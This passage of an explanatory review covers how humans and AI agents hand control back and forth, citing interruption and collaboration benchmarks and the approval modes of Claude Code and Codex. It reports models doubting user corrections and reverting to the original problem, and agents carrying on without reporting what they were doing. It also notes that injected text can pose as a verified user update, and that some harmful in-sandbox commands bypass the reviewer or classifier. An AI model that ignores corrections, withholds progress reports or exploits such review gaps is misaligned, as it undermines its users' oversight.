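| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

Revisions made the largest difference, because an agent that continues with the wrong date or product almost never reaches the right answer, while one that keeps an unnecessary condition can still reach it by luck.

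Even the best model failed nearly half of the tasks after receiving the correction. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of those failures the interruption caused, because it doesn't include a third run in which the agent has the corrected request from the start. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for these models even without an interruption.

In a failure closely resembling the booking example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and had the map recalculate the route before answering.

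Recovery needed few extra actions but sometimes a lot of extra text. After an addition, every model's average number of actions differed by less than one from the run without the message. Haiku generated 44 percent more text and Opus 8 percent more. Much of Haiku's increase came from tasks it failed both with and without the message. When an addition turned a failure into a success, Opus took about two fewer actions than in its failed run and wrote slightly less. After a retraction, every model took fewer actions on average, probably because the unnecessary condition had made the uninterrupted agent search longer.

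Zou and colleagues also tried three corrections of mixed kinds in a row. Opus completed 42 percent of these tasks, less than after any single correction, so combining several changes seems to be harder. DeepSeek's score fell only from 35 tasks to 34 after the third message, which is too small a difference to support their description of it as getting worse.

The paper's finding that weaker models do worse when the message arrives late is also unreliable. The results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

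### Interrupting a model while it reasons

InterruptBench delivers its messages between actions, but a user may also interrupt while a model is still working out what to do. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested this on mathematics and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first released in October 2025). They recorded a model's full reasoning on each problem, cut it off between 10 and 90 percent of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. The main tests used three 2025 models with public weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

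The researchers named three kinds of failure. The names sound like emotions, but they describe patterns in the text that the models produced.

| What the user does | What goes wrong | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demands an answer immediately | Reasoning leakage: the model carries on reasoning inside its answer, for example in code comments | Answers up to ten times longer than normal |
| Asks the model to hurry | Panic: the model stops reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer | Accuracy down by up to 30 percent on hard problems |
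| Corrects the problem | Self-doubt: the model questions the correction and goes on with the original problem | Accuracy down by up to 60 percent after late corrections, with self-doubt in roughly 80 percent of the errors |

In one programming problem, the user corrected the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. The model went back to the original problem and objected that the lowest score there was 0. It made this mistake even though it had been instructed to expect updates from the user.

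Wu and colleagues followed the correction with a few sentences, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. The result also points to a security problem, because a web page could contain the same sentences. An agent's software should therefore verify that a message comes from the user by checking the channel it arrives through, not by relying on the message's text.

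With this addition, the models usually needed less reasoning to continue after a correction than to start again. But when the problem is hard and the correction comes late, starting again may be worth the extra reasoning, because the models were more accurate when they had the correct problem from the beginning.

Larger models did not always do better. When asked to hurry, GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8 percent of cases and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 30.7 percent. Companies with closed models don't let outsiders edit the reasoning midway, so Wu and colleagues could test these models only indirectly. They switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its reasoning as part of its answer. All three failures appeared, but the researchers caution that this doesn't test how the model normally reasons. The study used single problems without tools, so the percentages don't carry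 over directly to an agent working in a browser.

### When the user acts too

In both of these experiments, the user only sends messages. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also lets the user take actions, in a simulation of technical support for mobile phones. The agent can look up a customer's account and switch on services such as roaming, but only the user can operate the phone. If mobile data doesn't work because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to work that out from the user's answers and get the user to turn airplane mode off. A language model plays the user and can call 30 simulated phone functions.

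The benchmark contains 114 of these tasks, most of which combine several faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49 percent of them on a single attempt, o4-mini 42 percent and GPT-4.1 34 percent. The researchers also let the agent control the phone directly, to find out how much of the difficulty came from working with a user, and success rates were about 20 percentage points higher. *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios*, by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports a largest gap of 25 points. These three models are from the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

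This comparison is better than InterruptBench's for measuring how much cooperation hurts performance, because the faults to repair are the same in both versions. But some of the gap may come from the simulated user's mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured its error rate at 16 percent, including 6 percent that were critical.

The simulated user also operates the phone only when the agent asks, which makes the experiment easier to control. Real customers try things on their own and may change a setting, forget about it and then ask for help. The benchmark therefore leaves out the original problem from 1997, in which a person changes something unobserved and then hands control back. A researcher could add it by having the simulated user change one setting without mentioning it, then measuring how often the agent checks that setting before relying on it.

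### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A user can also change a task gradually, by mentioning its details one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first appeared in May 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how this affects a model's answers. They split complete instructions for tasks such as programming, mathematics and summarising into short pieces. The first piece gave the general request, and each later piece added one detail. A simulated user then revealed the pieces over several turns.

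Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the instruction came in parts over a conversation instead of all at once. The models' best attempts got only about 15 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task grew by 112 percent. A user who gets a poor result from a long conversation therefore can't conclude that the model is unable to do the task.

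Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the researchers ran a control in which the model received all the pieces in one message. PromptHub's *Why LLMs fail in multi-turn conversations and how to fix it* reports that even the weaker models kept 86 to 92 percent of their original performance in this control. Most of the loss therefore comes from spreading the details over several turns. A model that answers too early has to guess the missing details, and it may keep using its guesses after the user supplies the real ones. The agent that kept the wrong starting point on the map made much the same mistake.

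Newer models have improved only a little on this test. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported a retest by Laban's team on models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The accuracy loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming. Laban suspected losses could be worse in real use, because the simulated users were simple and never changed their minds. Losses could also be smaller for agents that stop to ask about missing details before they start.

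### Interventions that end by themselves

Some systems make handbacks harder than necessary because people can only let the machine run or switch it off. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes a third option, an intervention that changes the machine's behaviour for a limited time, after which the machine resumes its normal work.

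One of Herrmann's examples is the emergency braking system in a truck. The system may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front, so some drivers switch it off and then sometimes forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the system for a set time, so that drivers don't have to remember to switch it back on. The system signals when it is active again.

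He distinguishes six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning each one requires.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the machine | A car stops parking itself until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over for a while, or changes one decision | A driver steers past a construction site |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data or a rule | A car drives more slowly through attractive scenery |
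| 4 | Makes a temporary change to see what happens | A route planner avoids one road, to find out whether that is faster at rush hour |
| 5 | Schedules a temporary change | A garden gets less water for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | A house delays its energy-hungry appliances until the sun returns |

Herrmann also lists what an interface needs for people to intervene successfully. It should always show how the person and the machine are sharing control, including to anyone else the change affects. The person should be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects, without having to remember how things were before. The system should record interventions, ideally with the reasons for them. If people keep making the same intervention, somebody should change the system permanently.

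He derived the levels by analysis and acknowledges that no empirical studies support the requirements yet. He also could not find a complete interface of this kind to study.

Timed handback also suits some systems better than others. A braking system can resume safely because it constantly takes fresh readings of the road. A coding agent that resumed after ten minutes might find the programmer halfway through a change, with the code temporarily broken. It should wait for her signal, then check what has changed.

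### Checkpoints, undo and a restated goal

That check is easier if the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the work, whenever the person takes over. The agent can then compare the copy with the current version and examine only the differences, much as the robot checked only its arms. But a checkpoint covers only what the system copied, which may include the project's files but not the customer database that the programmer updated by hand.

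Checkpoints also allow undo, but restoring one can erase work the other party has done since. Suppose an agent edits a report and the system saves a checkpoint, then the user rewrites the introduction, and then the agent damages a table. Restoring the checkpoint repairs the table but erases her new introduction. If the system logs who made each change, it can reverse only the agent's last edit. Even this may not be enough when one change depends on another. If she had written a paragraph about the figures in the damaged table, someone would have to check that paragraph too.

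A log of both parties' actions also helps when control is handed back. Kortenkamp and colleagues suggested recording what the robot had observed of the person's work, so that the two could find errors and omissions in the robot's memory. In the traveller's case, the agent could learn from an entry such as "user changed the flight at 14:05" that the website had not made the switch by itself. The entry would not explain why the user switched, so it is useful to record reasons too, as Herrmann suggested. A note such as "meeting moved to eleven" would settle the question of the deadline.

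Most people won't write such notes, so the agent should restate the goal when something doesn't fit. It could tell the traveller that the flight she chose costs $345 and lands at 9:40, after her 9:00 deadline, and ask whether to buy it. Her answer would settle both whether the deadline still applies and whether the agent may buy the ticket.

Research on conversations supports restating what the user wants. According to The Decoder, Laban's team recommends that when a conversation goes wrong, the user ask the model to summarise all of their requests and start a new conversation with the summary. In the original study, the team also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a final message that repeated every earlier detail, which recovered part of the loss. A summary written by the model can leave out a condition or include one of the model's own wrong guesses, so the user should check it before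 the agent relies on it.

Asking for confirmation at every handback would waste the user's attention. If the traveller had only corrected the spelling of her name, the agent could re-read the form and carry on. It should interrupt her to ask when her changes conflict with something she said earlier, or when the next step is hard to undo and her approval no longer covers it.

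## Keeping goals and plans known to both sides

The traveller's agent can restate her goal when her changes conflict with it, but by then the misunderstanding already exists. People who work together often catch misunderstandings sooner because they build common ground by continually checking, mostly without thinking about it, that they mean the same thing.

### Signal, acknowledgement and repair

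The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people establish shared knowledge in conversation. In his account, one person gives a signal, such as a sentence or a pointing finger, but its meaning becomes shared knowledge only when the other gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence can be a nod, a repetition or the right next action. If it is missing or looks wrong, one of them makes a repair by asking a question or rephrasing. They move on when both believe they have understood each other well enough for the purpose, so two surgeons check more carefully than two people choosing a film.

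This effort makes later exchanges shorter. In a 1986 experiment, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people put twelve abstract figures in the same order without seeing each other's figures. The person giving directions used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 by the sixth. In one case, a long description of somebody ice skating with both arms out became "the ice skater", which worked only because the pair had already established together which figure it meant.

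An acknowledgement can also hide a misunderstanding, as it did in the deadliest accident in aviation. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same foggy runway at Tenerife. As the KLM aircraft began its takeoff, its co-pilot radioed that they were "now at takeoff". The controller thought they were waiting in position. He answered "OK" and then told them to stand by, but the Pan Am crew, still taxiing on the runway, transmitted at the same moment, so the KLM crew heard the "OK" followed by noise. The collision killed 583 people. If the controller had repeated back what he thought the message meant, he might have exposed the misunderstanding. Controllers and pilots now reserve the word "takeoff" for giving or cancelling the takeoff clearance.

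In 2007, Eric Horvitz used Tenerife to illustrate what a machine would need to take part in this process. It would have to estimate what its partner is paying attention to and has understood, what problem the partner is trying to solve, and what each of them intends and can contribute. Because it could never be certain of any of this, it would have to decide when to act and when to pause to find out more, and his threshold rule is one way to do that. It would also have to show how well it thinks the two of them understand each other. Horvitz imagined an on-screen light that glows green when understanding is good, yellow when there is some confusion, and red when the joint work is probably failing.

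The light would help only if the machine could detect its own confusion. The controller at Tenerife was not confused, so his light would have been green. Horvitz's other suggestion suits that case better. A separate system would follow both sides of a conversation, infer what each party believes, and warn them or delay the plan when the beliefs don't match.

### Ten challenges for a machine teammate

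*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) turned the same ideas about human teams into requirements for machines. It begins with the Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together and to repair misunderstandings. Drivers on a motorway have one even though they are going to different places. Anyone who leaves the compact has to signal it. A driver rushing somebody to hospital, for example, may turn on her hazard lights to warn others that she no longer intends to drive as they expect. The co-pilot of flight 447 who took back priority over the controls gave no such signal.

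The first of the ten challenges is joining the compact, and the last is limiting the effort that coordination takes. The other eight fall into three groups.

| What the machine must be able to do | Challenges in the group | What this could mean for the traveller's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Be predictable | Model what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty; act in ways they can foresee | It doesn't silently start booking aisle seats because she chose one last time |
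| Be directable | Accept new limits while it works; negotiate goals; treat every plan as open to joint revision | She can raise the price limit during the search, and it can report that no flight meets her deadline |
| Show its intentions | Make its status and next actions obvious; interpret its partners' signals; draw attention to what matters | It points out that the last flight tonight is nearly full, without listing forty others |

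These requirements conflict, because a machine that adapts to its user's habits becomes harder to predict. Klein and colleagues thought that the user might then be reluctant to adapt in return. As a partial solution, they suggested policies, which are explicit limits that people can change at any time without rewriting the machine's program. The traveller's rule about asking before paying is one such policy. It lets her predict what the agent will do at the payment page, even if she can't predict which flights it will find.

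Showing more information also takes more attention. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to make sure. The display had made the information available to everyone but hadn't made it common ground, so the commander had to do an aide's job. Klein and colleagues shared Norman's doubts about alarms with fixed thresholds, which tend to go off too early and too often, or too late.

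The paper argues from experience with human teams and doesn't test whether a machine that meets the ten challenges works better. Klein and colleagues expected no machine to enter fully into the compact. At best, they foresaw a partner like a novice or a young child, who takes things literally and misses nuance. That description now looks dated in one respect, because language models handle loosely worded requests far better than any agent of 2004. But fluent language makes acknowledgements less informative. The agent that acknowledged a new starting point still left the old one in the map's "From" field, and on Clark's account that action was better evidence of what it had understood than its reply.

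### Movements that reveal a goal

A robot arm can signal its goal by the way it moves. Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table, and the person wants to avoid reaching for the same cup as the robot. The robot's most efficient path is often a poor clue to which cup it will take, because the paths to two neighbouring cups start out almost the same.

In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished two properties of movement that people tend to confuse. A movement is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work out the goal quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this distinction to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, which anyone who knows them would expect, but they write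 more carefully when someone else has to read their writing.

To plan a legible movement, the robot applies the formula for inferring a goal from excess cost to itself. It estimates what an observer would conclude from its own movement so far, and looks for the path with the highest value of

legibility = Σ weight(t) × P(true goal given the movement up to t) / Σ weight(t)

The weights are larger at the beginning, when the information is most useful.

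For example, suppose the robot's hand is 40 centimetres in front of two cups, which stand 20 centimetres apart, and it is going to pick up the one on the right. Both cups are equally likely targets at first, and every 2 centimetres of travel adds a penalty of 1 unit. If the hand takes the straight path, it moves 2.5 centimetres to the right in the first 10 centimetres forwards, and the probability that it is reaching for the right-hand cup rises to 0.69. If it swings out 7.5 centimetres to the right over the same forward distance, the probability rises to 0.91. The detour adds 1.4 centimetres to a 41-centimetre journey.

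A bigger detour would raise the calculated probability further, but at some point people's judgments stop matching the calculation. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be. They tested seven versions of a moving dot on 297 people recruited online, who each stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. Legibility rose with exaggeration up to a middle setting and then stopped rising. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident halfway through than those who saw the middle one, and were more likely to think the dot was going to neither goal.

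In an earlier video experiment with a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human actor, legible movements had a real but small benefit over predictable ones, meaning ordinary efficient movements. They averaged 6.75 against 5.73 on a score that combined speed and accuracy, where random guessing would have given 2.5. The formula assumes that the robot knows what movement people expect, and this turned out to be a weak point. When the researchers asked five people how HERB would reach for a bottle, they got five different answers. One thought the hand was too big to go straight there without knocking something over, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

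People who worked beside the real HERB gained more clearly from legible movement. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with the robot. It reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible movements, predictable movements, and "functional" ones, which reached the cup and avoided collisions but could wander on the way. Coordination was best with legible movement and worst with functional movement. Some participants thought the wandering arm was searching for something or trying to deceive them.

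The comparison with functional movement is somewhat unfair, because the researchers picked the least legible path from a small set the planner had produced. The comparison between legible and predictable movement is more interesting. The test used two cups close together, where a straight reach is ambiguous, so it shows what legible movement can do where it is most needed. With only one cup on the table, a detour to signal the goal would be unnecessary. Later research found that simple, straight movements can express intent just as well, depending on how humanlike the robot is.

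Participants also rated the legible movements as more predictable, although they were less predictable by the researchers' definition. This effect disappeared in a follow-up where people didn't need to infer the robot's goal. Dragan and colleagues think people rationalised whichever movement was easier to work with as the one they had expected. A questionnaire on whether a machine behaves as expected may therefore partly measure how easy the machine is to work with.

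### Plans, reasons and uncertainty

Some agents have to display their intentions because they can't convey them through movement. A software agent has no body to move, and an agent that plans for a whole fleet of vehicles has too much to convey. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what to display, based on the three parts of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review of work with the model, describes the model's levels, and the table shows how they apply to the traveller's agent.

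| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and plan | "I'm going to book the 18:20 flight." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "It's the cheapest that lands before nine tomorrow." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "You'd have 40 minutes to change planes, which may be too short." |

The second level lets a person correct a plan for reasons the agent doesn't have, such as a meeting that has moved.

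*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the value of these levels. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because outside information, such as a commander's intention, changed which plan was best.

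The agent's first choice was correct in five of the eight recommendations, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. A good display had to help people accept the five correct recommendations and reject the three wrong ones. Performance and trust improved as the agent showed more information, and neither workload nor response time increased.

The rise in trust in an agent that was wrong so often is reassuring only because people's decisions also improved. The lack of extra workload may depend on the task. In 2014, Tove Helldin and colleagues had found that people classified targets better and trusted a sensor system more when they were shown how accurate and how uncertain it was, but they also made decisions more slowly and had a higher workload. There was little evidence either way, as the Australian defence research organisation DST Group counted only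 five experiments that had varied the level of transparency.

One of those experiments used a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when its display included predictions as well as reasons. Showing the robot's uncertainty too brought no further benefit. The differences were modest, and workload was about the same with every display, according to the 2018 review.

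More explanation can make people less careful. Julia Wright and colleagues studied people guiding a convoy with help from RoboLeader, a route-planning agent. In the first of two experiments, people were less likely to accept the agent's suggestions complacently when it gave its reasons. When it added further information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency returned and performance fell. In the second experiment, people had more information about their surroundings, and the agent's reasons made little difference.

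### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can make a recommendation more convincing whether or not the recommendation is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this in 2021 with an AI system that was about as accurate as the people using it. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. They did better with the system's recommendations than without them, but adding explanations did not improve their results over just showing how confident the system was. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, including when it was wrong.

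A difference in what participants knew could explain why this result seems to contradict Mercado's. Mercado's participants had information that the agent lacked, so the agent's stated plan and reasons could show them where that information mattered. Bansal's participants had the same text as the system, so they had little to compare an explanation with except their own reading, which was no more accurate than the system's.

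Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer much easier to check. They used mazes, where checking a marked route takes far less time than finding one. This suggests that an agent should choose explanations its user can test. If an agent tells a traveller "I left out two flights with overnight stops", she can check the claim in seconds and may want to dispute it. "This flight best fits your preferences" may reassure her, but it gives her nothing to check.

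### What people leave unsaid

The person's goals are also hard to see, partly because she leaves out whatever she assumes the other party already knows. "Get me home by nine" doesn't specify which airport she means, whether she has a suitcase or where she likes to sit. A colleague who had booked her last ten trips could fill in most of this, but she may type the same sentence to a new agent that can't. She is also less likely to notice what she left out than she would be in person, where a puzzled look would prompt her to say more.

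Matsumoto and Riek (2022), in *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*, describe a related problem, which is that people may overestimate what a robot can handle. Suppose a factory robot holds up a part while a worker attaches something underneath, and the company then slightly changes the part where the robot grips it. The worker may reasonably expect the robot to cope, because almost any person would, but it may drop the part. The robot may also fail to recognise that the changed part is outside its training. Matsumoto and Riek conclude that each side has to communicate what it can do and its estimate of the task's risk, because neither has all the relevant information.

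A language model can ask for missing information if it detects the gap. Horvitz studied the subject again in 2025, with Omar Shaikh and others, using records of real conversations. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Conversations were also more likely to break down later when the two sides failed to establish common ground early.

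Asking more often helps only if the AI system asks the right questions. QuestBench, published by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang in 2025, gives models problems that lack exactly one fact and tests whether they can pick the question that would supply it. The leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only about 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. They sometimes chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given the missing fact. Recognizing what information is missing seems to be partly a separate skill from using that information to solve the problem.

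Preferences are harder still, because an AI system can't deduce that a traveller hates early flights. Cheng Qian and colleagues tested this in 2025 with UserBench, in which simulated users plan trips and reveal what they want gradually and often indirectly. On average, the models' answers satisfied all of a user's preferences only 20 percent of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30 percent of the preferences by asking.

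Coding agents can do much better when they ask users for missing details. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from descriptions of software faults and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. Questioning the user improved the agents' results by up to 74 percent compared with working from the vague description alone. But the agents had trouble telling vague descriptions from complete ones, so they would often have missed the chance to ask if no one had told them to.

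One cause may be how developers train the models. If training rewards each reply by itself, an immediate full answer tends to score better than a question, because a question doesn't yet give the user a result. In 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues instead rewarded replies for their estimated effect on the rest of the conversation, which they played out with simulated users. In a test with 201 people, the resulting model, CollabLLM, raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent.

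All of these results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well ask better questions. In the February 2026 retest, however, newer models still lost up to a third of their accuracy when instructions arrived in pieces, which suggests that the underlying problem remained. Simulated users also make asking look easier than it is, because they always answer and always know what they want. A real traveller may not know whether she minds a night flight until she sees that the alternative costs $200 more.

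### Plans that both sides can edit

A written plan shows the user what the agent has assumed at each step before it acts on those assumptions, so she can correct a step instead of trying to foresee every question. If the agent then works from the corrected plan, the plan also records what the two have agreed.

Cocoa, a research system that Kevin Feng and colleagues first described in December 2024, puts such a plan inside an ordinary document editor. Scientists use it for questions such as which methods others have tried on a problem. Cocoa is a nearly pure example of the collaborator role, one of the five user roles for agents that Feng also worked on. Magentic-UI, which Microsoft researchers released in 2025, applies a similar idea to an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

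| | Cocoa | Magentic-UI |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the plan | The agent, from a request in the user's document | The agent, from the user's request |
| Who may change it | The user can edit, add and delete steps, before and after some of them have run | The user can edit, add and delete steps or ask for changes in words, then approves the plan |
| Who carries out a step | The user or the agent, as the user assigns it | Usually the agent, but the user can take over the browser and hand it back |
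| How the user contributes during the work | Does her own steps and corrects the agent's results | Interrupts, answers questions or acts in the browser |

Cocoa's main addition is that each step has an owner. A researcher might let the agent search for papers, assign herself the choice of which ones matter, and then have the agent summarise those. The handovers are in the plan from the start, so both sides can see when each will come. Planning and execution also alternate. If the search finds nothing, she can rewrite the later steps without starting again, as in a computational notebook, where a scientist runs and revises a program one block at a time.

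Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat-based agent in a laboratory study of 16 researchers. People found Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week. The studies support the claim about control, but they are too small to show that the research itself improved, which would also be hard to measure in a week. Scientists may also be unusually willing to edit a plan because they have strong views about method. People who care mainly about the result, such as a traveller who wants to be home by nine, might approve the first plan they see.

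Working alone, Magentic-UI correctly answered 30.3 percent of the questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. With a simulated user who had extra information about how to solve each task, it answered 51.9 percent correctly. It asked that user for help in only 10 percent of the tasks, so the user's replies can account for at most 10 of the almost 22 points gained. The rest may have come from the user's changes to the plans.

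The experiment shows what a well-informed and tireless partner could add, but not what a typical user would add, since she may know less than the agent about how to find an obscure document. The researchers also observed real people using the system, but had no comparison that could separate the effect of the joint plan from that of the other controls. Both systems also depend on the agent doing what the plan states. A step such as "compare suitable flights" doesn't define "suitable", and two parties can agree on the words while meaning different things, as the pilots and the controller did at Tenerife.

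### Collaborating compared with working alone

Yijia Shao and colleagues made a more direct comparison with Collaborative Gym, a test environment also from December 2024. A person and an agent share a workspace, such as a travel itinerary or a page of data analysis, and either can edit it or send a message at any time. The agent can also choose to wait, which most agents built for solo work cannot do.

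Real users judged the results of the best collaborating agents against those of fully autonomous ones.

| Task | Comparisons that the collaborating agent won |
|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% |
| Analysing a table of data | 74% |
| Writing about related research | 66% |

The order makes sense if collaboration helps most when only the user knows the goal. What makes a holiday good depends largely on who is taking it, while some questions about a table of data have the same right answer for everybody. Part of the advantage may also arise because people prefer an itinerary they helped to make. Judges who had seen neither process could check whether the result was better, but not whether it was what the user wanted.

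Despite these wins, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 percent of the sessions with real users, such as agents leaving a message unanswered or carrying on without reporting what they were doing. In 40 percent of the sessions, the agent lacked situation awareness, for example by overlooking what it and the user had already done or settled.

The models in that test are now old, and the percentages have probably changed. A fully autonomous agent can't fail in either of these ways, because it has no partner to keep informed and nobody else edits its work. A benchmark that scores only solo performance would therefore miss both kinds of failure, and a developer who relied on it could choose a model that plans an excellent trip but doesn't detect that the user has just changed the dates.

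## Approvals and interruptions in deployed software agents

Many people interact with a software agent through approval prompts and a key that stops it, without ever editing a shared plan. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, let users choose how often those prompts appear and change the setting during a job.

### Five ways to share control

A programmer can approve each action before the agent takes it, or approve a plan and let the agent carry it out. She can grant standing permissions, such as permission to run the tests at any time. She can watch the agent work and interrupt it, or let a second model approve actions in her place.

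A user can also combine different forms of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Someone who rarely interrupts an agent may have put their effort into setting limits or reviewing its work.

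The table compares the Claude Code settings in Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, with the Codex settings that OpenAI documented in May 2026.

| What the user wants | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| To approve most actions | Manual mode asks before most file edits, commands and network access | The "untrusted" policy asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| To approve only what goes beyond a limit | "Accept edits" mode lets the agent change files in the project folder and asks about most other actions | The "on-request" policy lets the agent work inside a sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside |
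| To have a model approve | Auto mode sends riskier actions to a classifier | Auto-review sends requests to leave the sandbox to a reviewer agent |
| To see no prompts | One mode refuses whatever would need a prompt, and another skips nearly all checks | The "never" policy turns off prompts, and "full access" removes the sandbox as well |

A sandbox is a restricted area that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can typically touch only the current project, and its network access is off by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that turning on the reviewer agent changes who answers requests to leave the sandbox, but not what the sandbox allows. A harmful command that stays inside the sandbox may therefore never reach the reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode also skips review when the agent edits files in the project folder, but it sends most other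 commands to the classifier, even if they affect only that folder.

The products also have different defaults for new users. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for customers on one type of plan. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. In Codex, the user answers the prompts unless she changes the setting. Of the five user roles for agents, a new Codex user starts as an approver and a new Claude Code user as something closer to an observer.

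Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files and writes a plan but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. Each approval option also sets the permission mode for the work that follows, and one of them continues in auto mode. A user who meant only that the plan looked right may also have agreed to let the agent make individual edits without asking.

Plan mode can cause mode confusion because pressing Shift and Tab together approves the plan if an approval prompt is open, but leaves plan mode if no prompt is open. Degani and Heymann's method would identify this problem for any user whose mental model includes only one meaning for the keys. A status bar shows the current mode, but it helps only if the user looks at it before pressing the keys.

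People can also set limits in ordinary language. If someone in auto mode tells the agent not to push her code to a shared repository, the classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block any push. But the limit exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost if the software drops that message when condensing a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

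### What changes with experience

Some of the most detailed figures on how people use these settings come from the vendor, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses Claude Code sessions and requests that other companies' software sent to Anthropic's models. The researchers could not read the underlying records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify much of the data.

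Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it.

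Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may have better instincts about when to intervene. If so, their form of supervision may be just as good as checking each action.

Another possible explanation is that experienced users have longer turns, which give them more chances to interrupt. An agent that stops for approval after every command leaves its user little to interrupt, while one that runs for ten minutes can be interrupted at many points. The February study doesn't break down turn length by experience, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published in June, offers a rough substitute. Each prompt from a novice typically led to about five actions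 by the agent, and each prompt from an expert led to about 12.

Suppose every action carries the same chance of an interruption, whoever the user is. If a turn with five actions has a 5 percent chance, a turn with 12 actions has a chance of

1 − 0.95^(12/5) = 0.116

or about 12 percent. That is more than the 9 percent that Anthropic observed, so longer turns could account for the whole increase without any improvement in supervision.

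Task expertise is an imperfect substitute for experience, because the June study rated how well people knew the task, not how long they had used the product. Experts also take on different work. Among similar tasks, each step up the study's five-point expertise scale came with only 9 percent more actions per turn, or about 41 percent more from bottom to top. Turns with 41 percent more actions would raise a 5 percent interruption rate to about 7 percent, which is half of the increase in interruptions. To explain the whole increase, experienced users' turns would need about 84 percent more actions than new users' turns.

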